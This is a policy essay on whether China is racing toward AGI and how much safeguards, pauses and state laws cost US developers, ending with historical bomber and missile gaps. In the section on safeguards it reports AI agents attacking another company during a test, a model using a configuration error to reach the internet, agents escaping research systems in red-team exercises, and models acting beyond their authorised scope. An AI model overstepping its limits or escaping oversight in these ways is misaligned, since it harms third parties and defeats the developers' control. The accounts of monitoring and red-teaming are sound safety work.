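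Evaluators can test these forecasts as new models appear. If Chinese progress depends mainly on American chips and on copying American models, the lag should lengthen over the next few generations wherever the United States cuts off both. If it depends mainly on Chinese skill, the lag should stay near six months or shrink, even under tighter controls. The test will work only if they keep some of their tasks secret and use the same ones each time.

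## What do the rivals intend, and how can anyone tell?

Tests of Chinese models measure what the models can do, but they don't show whether China's government is trying to build AGI before the United States does. Chinese models could be six months behind American ones even if the government had no such goal. Evidence about intentions is harder to get, but people can check a claim about them if it is specific enough. US intelligence officials once checked one made by the head of OpenAI.

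### "I've heard things"

The New Yorker reported in April 2026, in an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, that from 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a state programme comparable to the one that built the atomic bomb. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep pace. When officials asked for his source, he replied "I've heard things", according to Landymore in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*. Kanchwala (2026) writes in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* that he made similar claims at several meetings and promised proof but never provided it. Officials investigated and found no evidence of such a project, and one told the New Yorker that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

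Landymore takes this to mean that Altman made the claim up, but the official did not go that far. A salesman can exaggerate something he believes, and Altman may have heard a garbled account of something real, since China published its national AI plan in July 2017. But he liked the comparison before he applied it to China. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz recalls that Altman emailed Elon Musk in May 2015 to say that "we need a Manhattan project" for AI. Marantz explains that Altman gave China the role of the Nazis when he spoke about national security, and gave Google that role when he spoke about business.

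Altman called the investigation "incendiary" and published a long reply, admitting that he was conflict-averse and had made many mistakes. The passages in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* do not include a response to the China claim. OpenAI did dispute a related story in the New Yorker article. The New Yorker reported that Greg Brockman had suggested in 2017 that the company could enrich itself by playing China, Russia and other powers against one another, perhaps through a bidding war. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the idea as a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation would need to fund the company. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, OpenAI called this account "ridiculous" and said that staff had only discussed ways to encourage cooperation between nations. The New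 Yorker says it reviewed documents showing that executives liked the plan and dropped it only after employees talked of quitting.

Some of OpenAI's critics in the article have interests of their own. Clark now works for Anthropic, and Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive helped compile the staff memos behind the article's wider criticism of Altman. The verdict on the Chinese project is better evidence, because it came from an official whose job was to investigate it. It is still one unnamed person's summary, and failing to find a secret project does not prove there was none. But a project on that scale would need buildings, staff and a large budget, so finding no trace of one counts against the claim.

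### A race without a footnote

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000, has a better reputation for evidence than a company seeking funds. The newsletter Hyperdimensional described it as well respected in Washington. On 19 November 2024 the Commission published 32 recommendations, the first of which called for a Manhattan Project-like programme, MeriTalk reported. The Commission also wanted the Pentagon to give the programme national priority. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who advised Palantir's chief executive, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

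Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* checked the Commission's report for evidence that China was racing to build AGI. The report has 793 pages and 344 endnotes but mentions AGI only a handful of times, always where it recommends an American programme, so it gives no citation for the claim that China was racing. The Commission did document China's wish to lead the world in AI, and wrote that the two countries were "neck and neck" across important technologies, as quoted in The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. But a country can want to lead an industry, and be level with its competitor in several technologies, without trying to be the first to build AGI.

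Obsolete also found technical mistakes. The Commission referred to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and described OpenAI as a model. It defined AGI both as matching human abilities and as surpassing the sharpest minds at every task, which are very different goals for a crash programme. These errors suggest that nobody who knew much about AI read the draft closely, but they have no bearing on what China wants.

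The Commission's recommendation might be sound even if Helberg was wrong. He also told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can shift the global balance of power. If AGI would shift that balance, the United States has a reason to pursue it whatever China is doing. However, a country without a rival can take its time over safety, so the case for a wartime pace still depends on there being a race. The commissioners may have seen classified evidence that they could not publish, but they could have told readers it existed. The omission matters because, according to Axios (2025), the annual report serves as a roadmap for Congress.

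### What China's government has written

The State Council's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 included a target of one trillion yuan for the value of the AI industry. Obsolete finds this target only slightly more ambitious than what commercial analysts already expected of the Chinese market in 2030. A government that expected AGI by then would presumably have hoped for much more. The State Council also planned laws and ethical norms for AI. The plan is reasonable evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted in 2017, but weak evidence of their private views after ChatGPT.

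The AI+ Initiative of August 2025 is more recent and more detailed. The State Council wants AI in factories, hospitals, schools and public services, and set a target for more than 70 per cent of users in key areas to have adopted smart devices and AI agents by 2027. The initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer, which compares it to Internet+, a 2015 programme for spreading internet services through the economy. Its most urgent aims are economic growth and coping with an ageing population.

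In its 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, the Chinese government promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer considers this wording cautious and thinks it commits China to no particular approach. The Chinese term, which translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", is also less loaded than "AGI" because it suggests a tool with many uses. But ministries and provinces take their priorities from five-year plans, so a short line in one can give officials a reason to fund research.

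China's main economic planning agency made the government's general view clearer in an article for the People's Daily, the party newspaper, that compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. An electricity grid makes a country richer for decades, but switching one on a few months before its rivals doesn't let a country dominate the world. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years ahead.

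China's AI+ plan doesn't mention AGI, but that cannot rule out a secret AGI programme, because a government would not announce one in a published plan. However, local officials, state banks and companies use these plans to learn what Beijing will reward. If Chinese leaders wanted the whole country to mobilise for AGI, they would have to tell a great many people, which would be hard while publishing instructions to work on something else.

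### Company ambitions and company budgets

Chinese companies talk about AGI more freely than their government does. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have all said they want to build it. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report in which Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's primary objective. It is therefore wrong to say that nobody in China is pursuing AGI. But Chinese executives, like American ones, have commercial reasons to talk about AGI, since a grand goal attracts investors and researchers.

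Chinese developers have much smaller budgets than their American rivals. Transformer reports that Z.ai had raised about two billion dollars from investors and its stock market listing by the spring of 2026, while Microsoft alone had put 13 billion into OpenAI. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because Z.ai is a small company. Alibaba is a better match for Microsoft or Google, and it announced in February 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan, about 53 billion dollars, on computing and AI over three years. The largest American companies each spend more than that in a single year.

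Chinese companies' low spending is weaker evidence of their intentions than it seems, because export controls limit what they can buy. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less capital. In her view, China's focus on applications suits its strengths in manufacturing, industrial data and mid-level engineers. But if a chip shortage is keeping Chinese companies from racing, they might start once they have more chips.

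A better test is how the state distributes the chips it has. Transformer calls central control of computing power a necessary condition for a serious state effort to build AGI as Silicon Valley understands it, and the Chinese government has so far made no concerted move to impose it. Instead, several companies have divided scarce chips among competing models. This is inefficient for winning a race to AGI, though it works quite well for getting cheap AI into many products.

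The condition applies only to AGI "as Silicon Valley understands it", meaning ever larger language models. Some leading Chinese scientists expect another route. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that scaling up language models will work, and he and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao think AGI will need a body to act in the physical world. A programme built on their ideas would need robots and laboratories, and perhaps much less computing power in one place, so foreign analysts who looked only for giant data centres could miss it. If Silicon Valley is right about which route works, however, such a programme might pose little threat.

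### Wide use, or a late start?

Most of this evidence supports the view that China mainly wants AI to be widely used. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Transformer that Chinese developers are "racing along other axes of progress", such as efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. This competition is real and could cost American companies a lot of business.

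The more worrying possibility is that China's aims are hidden or could change quickly. Leopold Aschenbrenner made the second argument in his 2024 essay, writing in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote that "if and when the CCP mobilizes in the race to AGI", China would be a formidable adversary. He was predicting a race, so evidence that China has not yet mobilised does not refute him. The prediction is plausible because Chinese leaders can read American essays on superintelligence, have built up whole industries within a decade, and could order private laboratories to work together more easily than an American president could.

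But a prediction that China will mobilise needs a time limit or a trigger. Without one, nobody can prove it wrong, because China could always mobilise the following year, and people can use the prediction to justify haste indefinitely.

The United States and China have started talking about AI. In the spring of 2026 they were considering official discussions, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading for the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Transformer. Bessent had just written that the real threat to AI safety was another nation setting the global standard. In September, after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference in names fits the view that Washington thinks more about superintelligence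 than Beijing does, but a government with a secret superintelligence programme would also have preferred a name that didn't mention it.

### The standards for a threat assessment

Intelligence agencies routinely face this sort of uncertainty. American analysts who write threat assessments, which are reasoned judgements of what a rival can do and intends to do, must follow Intelligence Community Directive 203. The current version, from 2015, requires them to describe how good and credible their sources are, separate what a source reported from what they assume or infer, explain their uncertainty, and consider alternative explanations.

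The directive also defines words of probability. "Very unlikely" means a chance of 5 to 20 per cent, "unlikely" means 20 to 45 per cent, and "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent. Confidence is separate and depends on how good the evidence and reasoning are. An analyst can think an event likely but have low confidence in that judgement because it rests on a single informant. The directive forbids analysts to put a probability and a level of confidence in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

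Altman's claim would have failed on sourcing because the source he gave was "I've heard things". Helberg's would have failed because he treated China's desire to lead in AI as a desire to reach AGI first, without considering that the two might differ. The directive didn't apply to either man, since it covers intelligence agencies and not companies or congressional commissions. But an official who hears such a claim can ask the questions an analyst would have to answer: who saw this, how would they know, and what else could explain it?

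To answer the third question, analysts can use analysis of competing hypotheses, a method Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. An analyst lists several explanations, compares the evidence with each, and looks above all for evidence that conflicts with one of them. People naturally start with a favourite explanation instead and collect facts that fit it, without noticing that the same facts fit the other explanations. The table below applies the method to China, with one piece of evidence in each row.

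| Evidence | China mainly wants wide use of AI | China has a secret state programme to reach AGI first | China is waiting, and would mobilise if AGI looked close |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI+ does not mention AGI | Fits | Fits, since the programme is secret | Fits |
| The Five-Year Plan includes exploring paths to general AI | Fits loosely | Fits | Fits well |
| Company heads say they are pursuing AGI | Fits, since companies have their own aims | Fits | Fits |
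| The state has not pooled computing power | Fits | Conflicts | Fits |
| China agreed to talks on AI | Fits | Fits, since talks might slow the United States | Fits |

Only the fourth row counts much against any of the explanations. Neither what AI+ leaves out, which critics of the race story often cite, nor the company statements that its supporters cite help much in telling the explanations apart. The line in the Five-Year Plan slightly favours the explanation that China is waiting over the one that it is interested only in applications. A government can easily agree to talks, whatever it intends. Accepting foreign inspectors in its data centres would be much more informative, because a government with a secret programme would be reluctant to do it.

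A calculation makes the difference between strong and weak evidence clearer. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis *H* after seeing evidence *E* is

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*H*) × P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E*)

where P(*E* | *H*) is the chance of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(*E*) is the overall chance of seeing it. Suppose an analyst begins by thinking all three explanations equally likely. AI+ would probably leave out AGI in any case, so let the chances of that be 90 per cent if China wants wide use, 80 per cent if it has a secret programme, and 85 per cent if it is waiting. For seeing no pooled computing power, let the chances be 95, 20 and 90 per cent. If China could hide its data centres well, the middle figure might be 70 instead of 20. All these numbers are invented, and each row below starts afresh from equal odds.

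| What the analyst learns | Wide use | Secret programme | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI+ leaves out AGI | 35% | 31% | 33% |
| No pooled computing power, and it would be hard to hide | 46% | 10% | 44% |
| No pooled computing power, but it would be easy to hide | 37% | 27% | 35% |

In the directive's vocabulary, a secret programme is "very unlikely" in the second row and "unlikely" in the third. The analyst has the same evidence in both, so the change comes entirely from an assumption about how well China can hide large data centres. Satellite images, electricity records and chip shipments can help test that assumption. An assessment that omitted it would seem more certain than it was.

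One weakness of the method is that whoever fills in the table decides what fits and what conflicts, and a determined analyst can explain away any conflict by assuming the secret programme is better hidden. In a 2018 experiment, David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami compared intelligence analysts who had just been trained in the method with colleagues who had not. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. The table is probably most useful as a record that lets others see where the reasoning went wrong.

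The evidence counts against a secret crash programme, but it barely indicates whether China simply wants useful AI or is waiting to see whether AGI is close. This distinction matters most, because a policy-maker could be relaxed about the first but would want early warning of the second. Possible warning signs include the state reserving imported chips for one laboratory, merging leading companies, stopping them from publishing their models, or keeping their researchers from travelling. Any of these could have an innocent explanation, so several together would be much stronger evidence than one. If China received many more American chips and spread them across cloud services and factories, that would support the view that it wants useful AI.

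Even a clear mobilisation would not prove that China had planned to race all along, because it might be a response to the United States. In July 2025, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its Action Plan, which begins by declaring a race for global dominance. She told Transformer that one Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. That is a single remark, and the participant may have wanted Americans to hear it. Even so, an analyst watching for Chinese mobilisation should also record what Washington did in the months before it.

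## How much of a lead do safeguards cost?

Whatever China intends, weakening safeguards helps an American developer stay ahead only if those safeguards were holding it back. Safeguards can hold a developer back by delaying each release, by slowing research month after month, or by using money and computing power that could have gone into a better model. People who argue about the race tend to treat these effects as interchangeable, but some reduce a lead much more than others.

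### One delay or many

Suppose a developer has a four-month lead in released models and starts holding every finished model for a 30-day review while its researchers work on the next one. Every model comes out 30 days later than it would have, so the lead shrinks to three months. It doesn't shrink again with the next release, because that model is also only 30 days late.

By contrast, a developer whose safeguard slows development by 5 per cent makes about 347 days' worth of progress in a year, so it loses about 18 days each year. The table shows how many days of a 120-day lead remain if the rival keeps its own pace.

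| Safeguard | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day review before every release | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Development 5 per cent slower | 102 | 84 | 65 |
| 14-day halt to all development once a year | 106 | 92 | 78 |

The review reduces the lead more at first, but after about 20 months the slowdown reduces it more. The loss could be smaller if the rival learns by copying the leader, because the rival would also slow down. But the review is a one-time delay only if researchers can keep working without the release. If they need the income or user data from one model to build the next, part of the delay recurs with each model.

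Anthropic waits 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve its successors. Research continues during the wait with the older model's help, so the time lost depends on how much better the new one is. If a company finishes four such models a year and each speeds up research by 10 per cent, it would lose nearly 6 days of research a year with a 14-day wait, and 24 to 36 days with the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei recommended. If each model sped up research by 50 per cent, the company would lose 28 days a year even with the 14-day wait.

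### Filters against weapons misuse

The best-documented drawbacks are those of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, AI filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that the filters increased the computing power needed to run a model by 23.7 per cent and refused an additional 0.38 per cent of requests, or about one in 260.

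A year later, Anthropic had a system that needed much less computation, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). A simple detector reads numbers that the model already computes while writing an answer, so screening every conversation adds almost no computation. The detector passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a separate, more computationally demanding classifier for a decision. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the system flagged 0.05 per cent of requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the additional computing cost at roughly 1 per cent.

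Anthropic says refusals fell by 87 per cent, which is correct against the 2025 figure. But when Cunningham and colleagues recreated the older design for comparison, it refused only 0.073 per cent of requests, so better tuning had probably achieved much of the reduction already. Some of the flagged requests may also have been real attempts to get help with weapons, in which case the rate of wrongful refusals is even lower.

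All these figures come from Anthropic, which argues for such safeguards and sells the models they protect, so it benefits if the overhead looks small. Outsiders have tried to break the classifiers, but the overhead figures are the company's own. Even the original 23.7 per cent would have done little to delay the next model, because the filters run when customers use a finished model. They affect development indirectly, by taking up chips and putting off some customers.

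Averages can also hide a heavy loss for one group. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it diverted almost all biology questions to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed general access "by weeks or months". The company avoided that delay for everybody by making the model nearly useless to biologists. In August it cut these diversions by about 85 per cent, but still considered the model unusable for professional biology research and drug development. It also runs a verification programme that gives life scientists looser safeguards on some of its models.

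When safeguards block a model from working in some field, a rival's slightly worse model may be the better product there. The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* observes that a test score obtained with the classifiers switched off describes a version of Fable 5 that the public cannot use. A developer can therefore be months ahead of its rivals in what it has built, but level with or behind them in what some customers can use.

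Some safeguards also slow rivals down. Anthropic limited Fable 5's help with building frontier AI models, and expected the limits to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Fortune (2026) reports that the company defended them as a way to avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". It later apologised and made the limits visible to users. Such limits would hinder a competitor that wanted Fable 5's help with its own model far more than they would the average customer.

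### Monitoring and staff

Safeguards that apply during training matter more to the race. In August 2026, OpenAI began requiring closer monitoring of its more capable models whenever they were trained or tested with access to tools. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which use more computing power. OpenAI said the monitoring overhead was roughly 20 per cent of the computing being monitored, but varied widely between tasks. It also wrote that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

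OpenAI published that estimate while explaining how its own agents had attacked another company, so it had a reason to show that it was making sacrifices. The overhead may also fall. Anthropic cut the overhead of its classifiers from about 24 per cent to 1 per cent in a year. OpenAI's monitoring is a harder task, though, because it involves detecting any unauthorised act by a capable agent, while the classifiers detect a short list of forbidden topics.

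Staff time is harder to count. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* reports that from early April Anthropic moved many employees, including about 150 product engineers, to work on security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic said this took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Customers would have wanted some of these improvements anyway, so only part of the staff time can be attributed to safety. In February, Anthropic had said its safeguards against less sophisticated weapon-makers came at "reasonable costs", but it gave no figure and warned that this might not hold for more capable models.

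### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026. OpenAI paused work in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July. In the same weeks, it slowed work on its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Anthropic paused work after Claude models took unauthorised actions during three tests. The table includes only pauses in training and testing.

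| Developer | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned run of the same kind of training | Until 28 August, start date not given |
| OpenAI, September | Such training, and internal use, of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some |
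| Anthropic, summer | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models | No end date given |

None of these was a complete stop. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests in August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that most of the company's reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, while some high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review or a better monitoring classifier.

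OpenAI's two dated pauses add up to 25 days, about 7 per cent of the year and between an eighth and a fifth of a four-to-seven-month lead over China. This is an upper limit on the lead lost, since other work continued and some of the paused teams could prepare for the restart. The delay to Astra is harder to measure because there is no original release date to compare with. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the timing had been unclear even before the slowdown. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the model's safeguards were sufficient for release, and AFP reported that the rollout began two days later.

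OpenAI may have lost more by shelving a model. In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The loss depends on how long OpenAI holds the model back and whether its researchers can use it in the meantime. If they can, the company mainly loses sales, but otherwise it may also take longer to build the next model.

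A training pause doesn't interrupt sales of models already on the market, so it reduces revenue only later, if the next product is late or worse. OpenAI's two posts don't include an estimate of lost revenue. Measurements from the autumn could hardly have detected whether the pauses helped Chinese developers, though most still put them six to seven months behind. The frontier on Epoch AI's index rises by about 15 points a year, or about 0.6 points in two weeks, while the uncertainty range around Epoch's May estimate of the gap was 4 points wide. Any effect of a pause in September would also show up only in models released months later.

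The pauses are even weaker evidence of how the American companies compare with each other, because both had slowed down. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted higher-risk training for several weeks. Anyone estimating in mid-August how much ground OpenAI was losing would have assumed that Anthropic was working at full speed. The forum post *Anthropic has some alignment problems* describes Anthropic's training pause as smaller than OpenAI's, but neither company has published enough to quantify the difference.

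Some of the time was also lost because OpenAI had not used safeguards earlier. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the protections already on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. It had not extended its monitoring to all training and tests in which models used tools. If OpenAI is right, using its existing protections more widely would have taken some computing power but might have saved the two weeks.

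The September pause also helped OpenAI find security flaws. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, and that OpenAI repaired these before restarting on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in a separate review and had not verified OpenAI's repairs. Closing such gaps may also keep spies out.

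Nobody knows what would have happened without the pauses. OpenAI might have released better models sooner, or it might have had a worse accident and stopped for longer. The companies also chose when to stop and for how long, and they would be more willing to pause when they had less to lose. Their experience is therefore a poor guide to how much of its lead a company would lose in a pause imposed by law. Still, Anthropic added its 14-day wait in November, which it is unlikely to have done if it thought it had lost its position over the summer.

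### When small costs add up

For companies that oppose AI laws, the combined cost of complying with them is a better argument than the cost of any one safeguard. A single test or report may be cheap, but each new law adds another, and lawyers have to check every release against all of them. If fifty states define a dangerous model or a reportable incident differently, a developer has to satisfy the strictest definition on each point. Much of the expense is also fixed, so a large company can easily absorb it, while a start-up may have to hire people it can't afford.

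Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and supports AI safety rules, tried to estimate the total cost of such rules. He looked mainly at California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require the largest developers to publish safety policies and test for catastrophic risks. The non-profits METR and Apollo Research do similar testing on annual budgets that he put at 5 million and 15 million dollars. He allowed 25 million dollars for a company that pays higher salaries and guessed that GPT-6 would cost 25 to 75 billion dollars to train, so testing would add at most 0.1 per cent. People at AI companies told him that most of the cost came from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total of 1 per cent of training costs. He added perhaps another 1 per cent for future requirements, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. On these figures, an American model that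 could have been 10 times as large as China's best would be about 9.8 times as large.

To turn this into time, let *D* be the one to two years, in days, that Alexander thinks a tenfold computing advantage is worth, and let *c* be the share by which safeguards raise the cost of training. The lead then shrinks by roughly

*D* × log₁₀(1 + *c*)

The formula assumes that a developer with a fixed budget trains a correspondingly smaller model.

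| Added cost | What it might represent | Days of lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Alexander's estimate for testing alone | Less than 1 |
| 2% | His estimate for current laws and the next round | 3 to 6 |
| 3% | The same, with a guess of 1% for the EU's Code of Practice on general-purpose AI | 5 to 9 |
| 6% | Fifty state laws at 1% each, with nine-tenths of the work shared | 9 to 18 |
| 20% | Monitoring like OpenAI's, if it applied to all computing | 29 to 58 |
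| 50% | Fifty state laws at 1% each, with nothing shared | 64 to 129 |
| 100% | Ten measures at 10% each | 110 to 220 |

Alexander's conversion from computing power to time probably overstates how much time extra computing power is worth, because it predicts a much longer lead over China than recent tests have found. Based on the measured lead, a tenfold advantage would be worth only about five and a half months, and the lower figures in the table would fall by more than half. These losses, like the one from the 30-day review, would happen only once, provided that both countries' computing power keeps growing at the same pace. If a smaller budget means fewer experiments and slower discoveries, part of the loss would recur.

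The weakest part of Alexander's estimate is its treatment of delay. His informants named delay as one of the main burdens, yet he expresses everything as a share of the training budget, which doesn't measure lost time. This may not matter much for the laws he examined, because a developer can run most tests while it prepares a release. But his figure would be far too low for a law that required government approval before every release.

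He also accepts that he might be wrong by a factor of ten and that ten such measures might follow, which together could decide a close race. The last row of the table shows that the loss would then be about as large as the whole lead. So the industry is right in principle to worry about measures accumulating, but it has to show that the ones lawmakers actually propose would cost anywhere near 10 per cent each.

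How much state laws slow a developer depends mostly on how much of the compliance work overlaps. Anthropic writes that California, New York and the EU have all started to require published frameworks for catastrophic risk, and that it responds with public documents, including a single compliance framework. This suggests that the situation in the sixth row is a long way off, and that harmonising definitions would remove much of the burden without removing the safeguards. But this is one company's experience with three sets of rules, and it doesn't prove that fifty would overlap as much.

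The complaint about small developers is right about fixed costs. Testing that costs $25 million a year would take nearly a quarter of Z.ai's 2025 revenue of $105 million. But the complaint is a weak objection to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which Alexander describes as aimed at the biggest companies. He thinks it fits Colorado's 2024 AI Act much better. By his account, that law requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for decisions to assess it every year for discrimination, notify the people affected and hear their appeals. He argues that small firms might give up on AI, and that a few niches could be left to a single company with a good legal team. This would do the most harm in applications, where China is strongest. An American official worried about the race with China could reasonably oppose a law like Colorado's and support SB 53.

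Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, goes further than Alexander and argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that good regulation often speeds up innovation. He writes that clear rules reduce uncertainty about liability and that investment flows towards regulated markets. His example is the car industry, where he believes environmental standards created Tesla and BYD. He acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns the environment. A 2017 review that he cites, by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. Small effects help the case for AI laws, but they don't show that regulation speeds up innovation. Carmakers also had years to adapt, while the lead in AI is a matter of months.

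The classifiers are the closest thing in AI to a test of Abiri's idea. Anthropic says its own safety policy pushed it to develop them, and within a year it had made them far cheaper and harder to break. Abiri expects regulation to produce this kind of innovation, but these improvements did not make the next model arrive any sooner.

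## How have earlier arms-race and inevitability claims turned out?

Whether a few lost weeks matter depends on how dangerous the rival is. It may be years before anyone knows if today's warnings about China are right, but historians have been able to check similar warnings about earlier weapons. Americans overestimated Germany's progress toward an atomic bomb, and later the Soviet bomber fleet and missile force. Western governments also badly underestimated the Soviet Union's biological weapons.

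### The German atomic bomb

The fear of a German atomic bomb was at first based on good evidence. Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and in April 1939 the German government started a uranium research programme and banned uranium exports (Quinn, 2014, *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*). That August, Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt to urge an American programme. Leading scientists later warned that Germany might be as much as two years ahead.

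In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the American bomb project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote that the Germans could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American bombs were due. Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany. He assumed that German physicists knew what he knew, and he wanted his superiors to speed up the work. The Germans did know roughly what he knew, but they had drawn a different conclusion from it.

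That same month, Germany decided against a crash programme. According to Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl's *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Albert Speer, who ran arms production, and the physicists thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war. Germany also needed the workers and materials for other weapons. It kept a modest research programme on reactors. At the time, the United States was moving from research to production, and at its peak the Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of US GDP.

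By the end of 1943 British intelligence had largely worked out that Germany was not building an atomic bomb. It had a source in German scientific publishing, could easily follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in Germany's nuclear programme, and saw no factories of the size a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German atomic attack was unlikely. But he refused to treat the question as settled, because failing to find a bomb project did not prove there wasn't one.

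Captured documents supplied better proof. The Alsos Mission, a unit of soldiers and scientists, followed the Allied armies through Europe to seize nuclear materials and question German researchers. In Strasbourg in November 1944, it found what its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, later called "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons. At the time, he wanted further confirmation. Groves was not fully convinced until the Allies had captured the German scientists in spring 1945.

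The discovery that there was no German bomb to deter did not stop the American project. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who resigned after learning this. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and dropped the next two on Japan, which had no serious nuclear programme.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In the mid-1950s, American intelligence credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of long-range bombers. One source of this overestimate was a Moscow air show in July 1955, where Soviet pilots apparently flew the same aircraft past the crowd more than once. According to Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022), the Soviet Union had only 30 M-4 bombers in 1956 and built 93 in all, and design flaws kept them from reaching the American mainland. The Soviets were also building another long-range bomber, the Tu-95, so their total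 was higher, but still far below the American forecasts.

Photographs from the U-2, a spy plane that began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956, showed far fewer bombers on the airfields than analysts had expected. That summer, Congress gave the Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested. Belfield also blames the bomber gap for the growth of the American fleet to more than 2,500 bombers. This probably overstates the gap's effect, because many of these were medium-range aircraft that the Air Force had ordered before 1954.

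The missile gap lasted longer. The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite in October. In November a panel advising Eisenhower warned in the Gaither Report that the United States was falling behind. Strategists feared that Soviet missiles could destroy most American bombers on the ground and leave the country unable to strike back. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on the problem at RAND, described the secret forecasts in his memoirs. The table compares them with the National Intelligence Estimates, which were the intelligence agencies' joint judgements.

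| Source | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| National Intelligence Estimate, August 1958 | Could reach 100 in 1960, and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| Air Force and CIA forecasts of the same summer, according to Ellsberg | Several hundred by 1960 or 1961, thousands later in the decade |
| National Intelligence Estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| The 1961 count, according to Ellsberg | 4 missiles |

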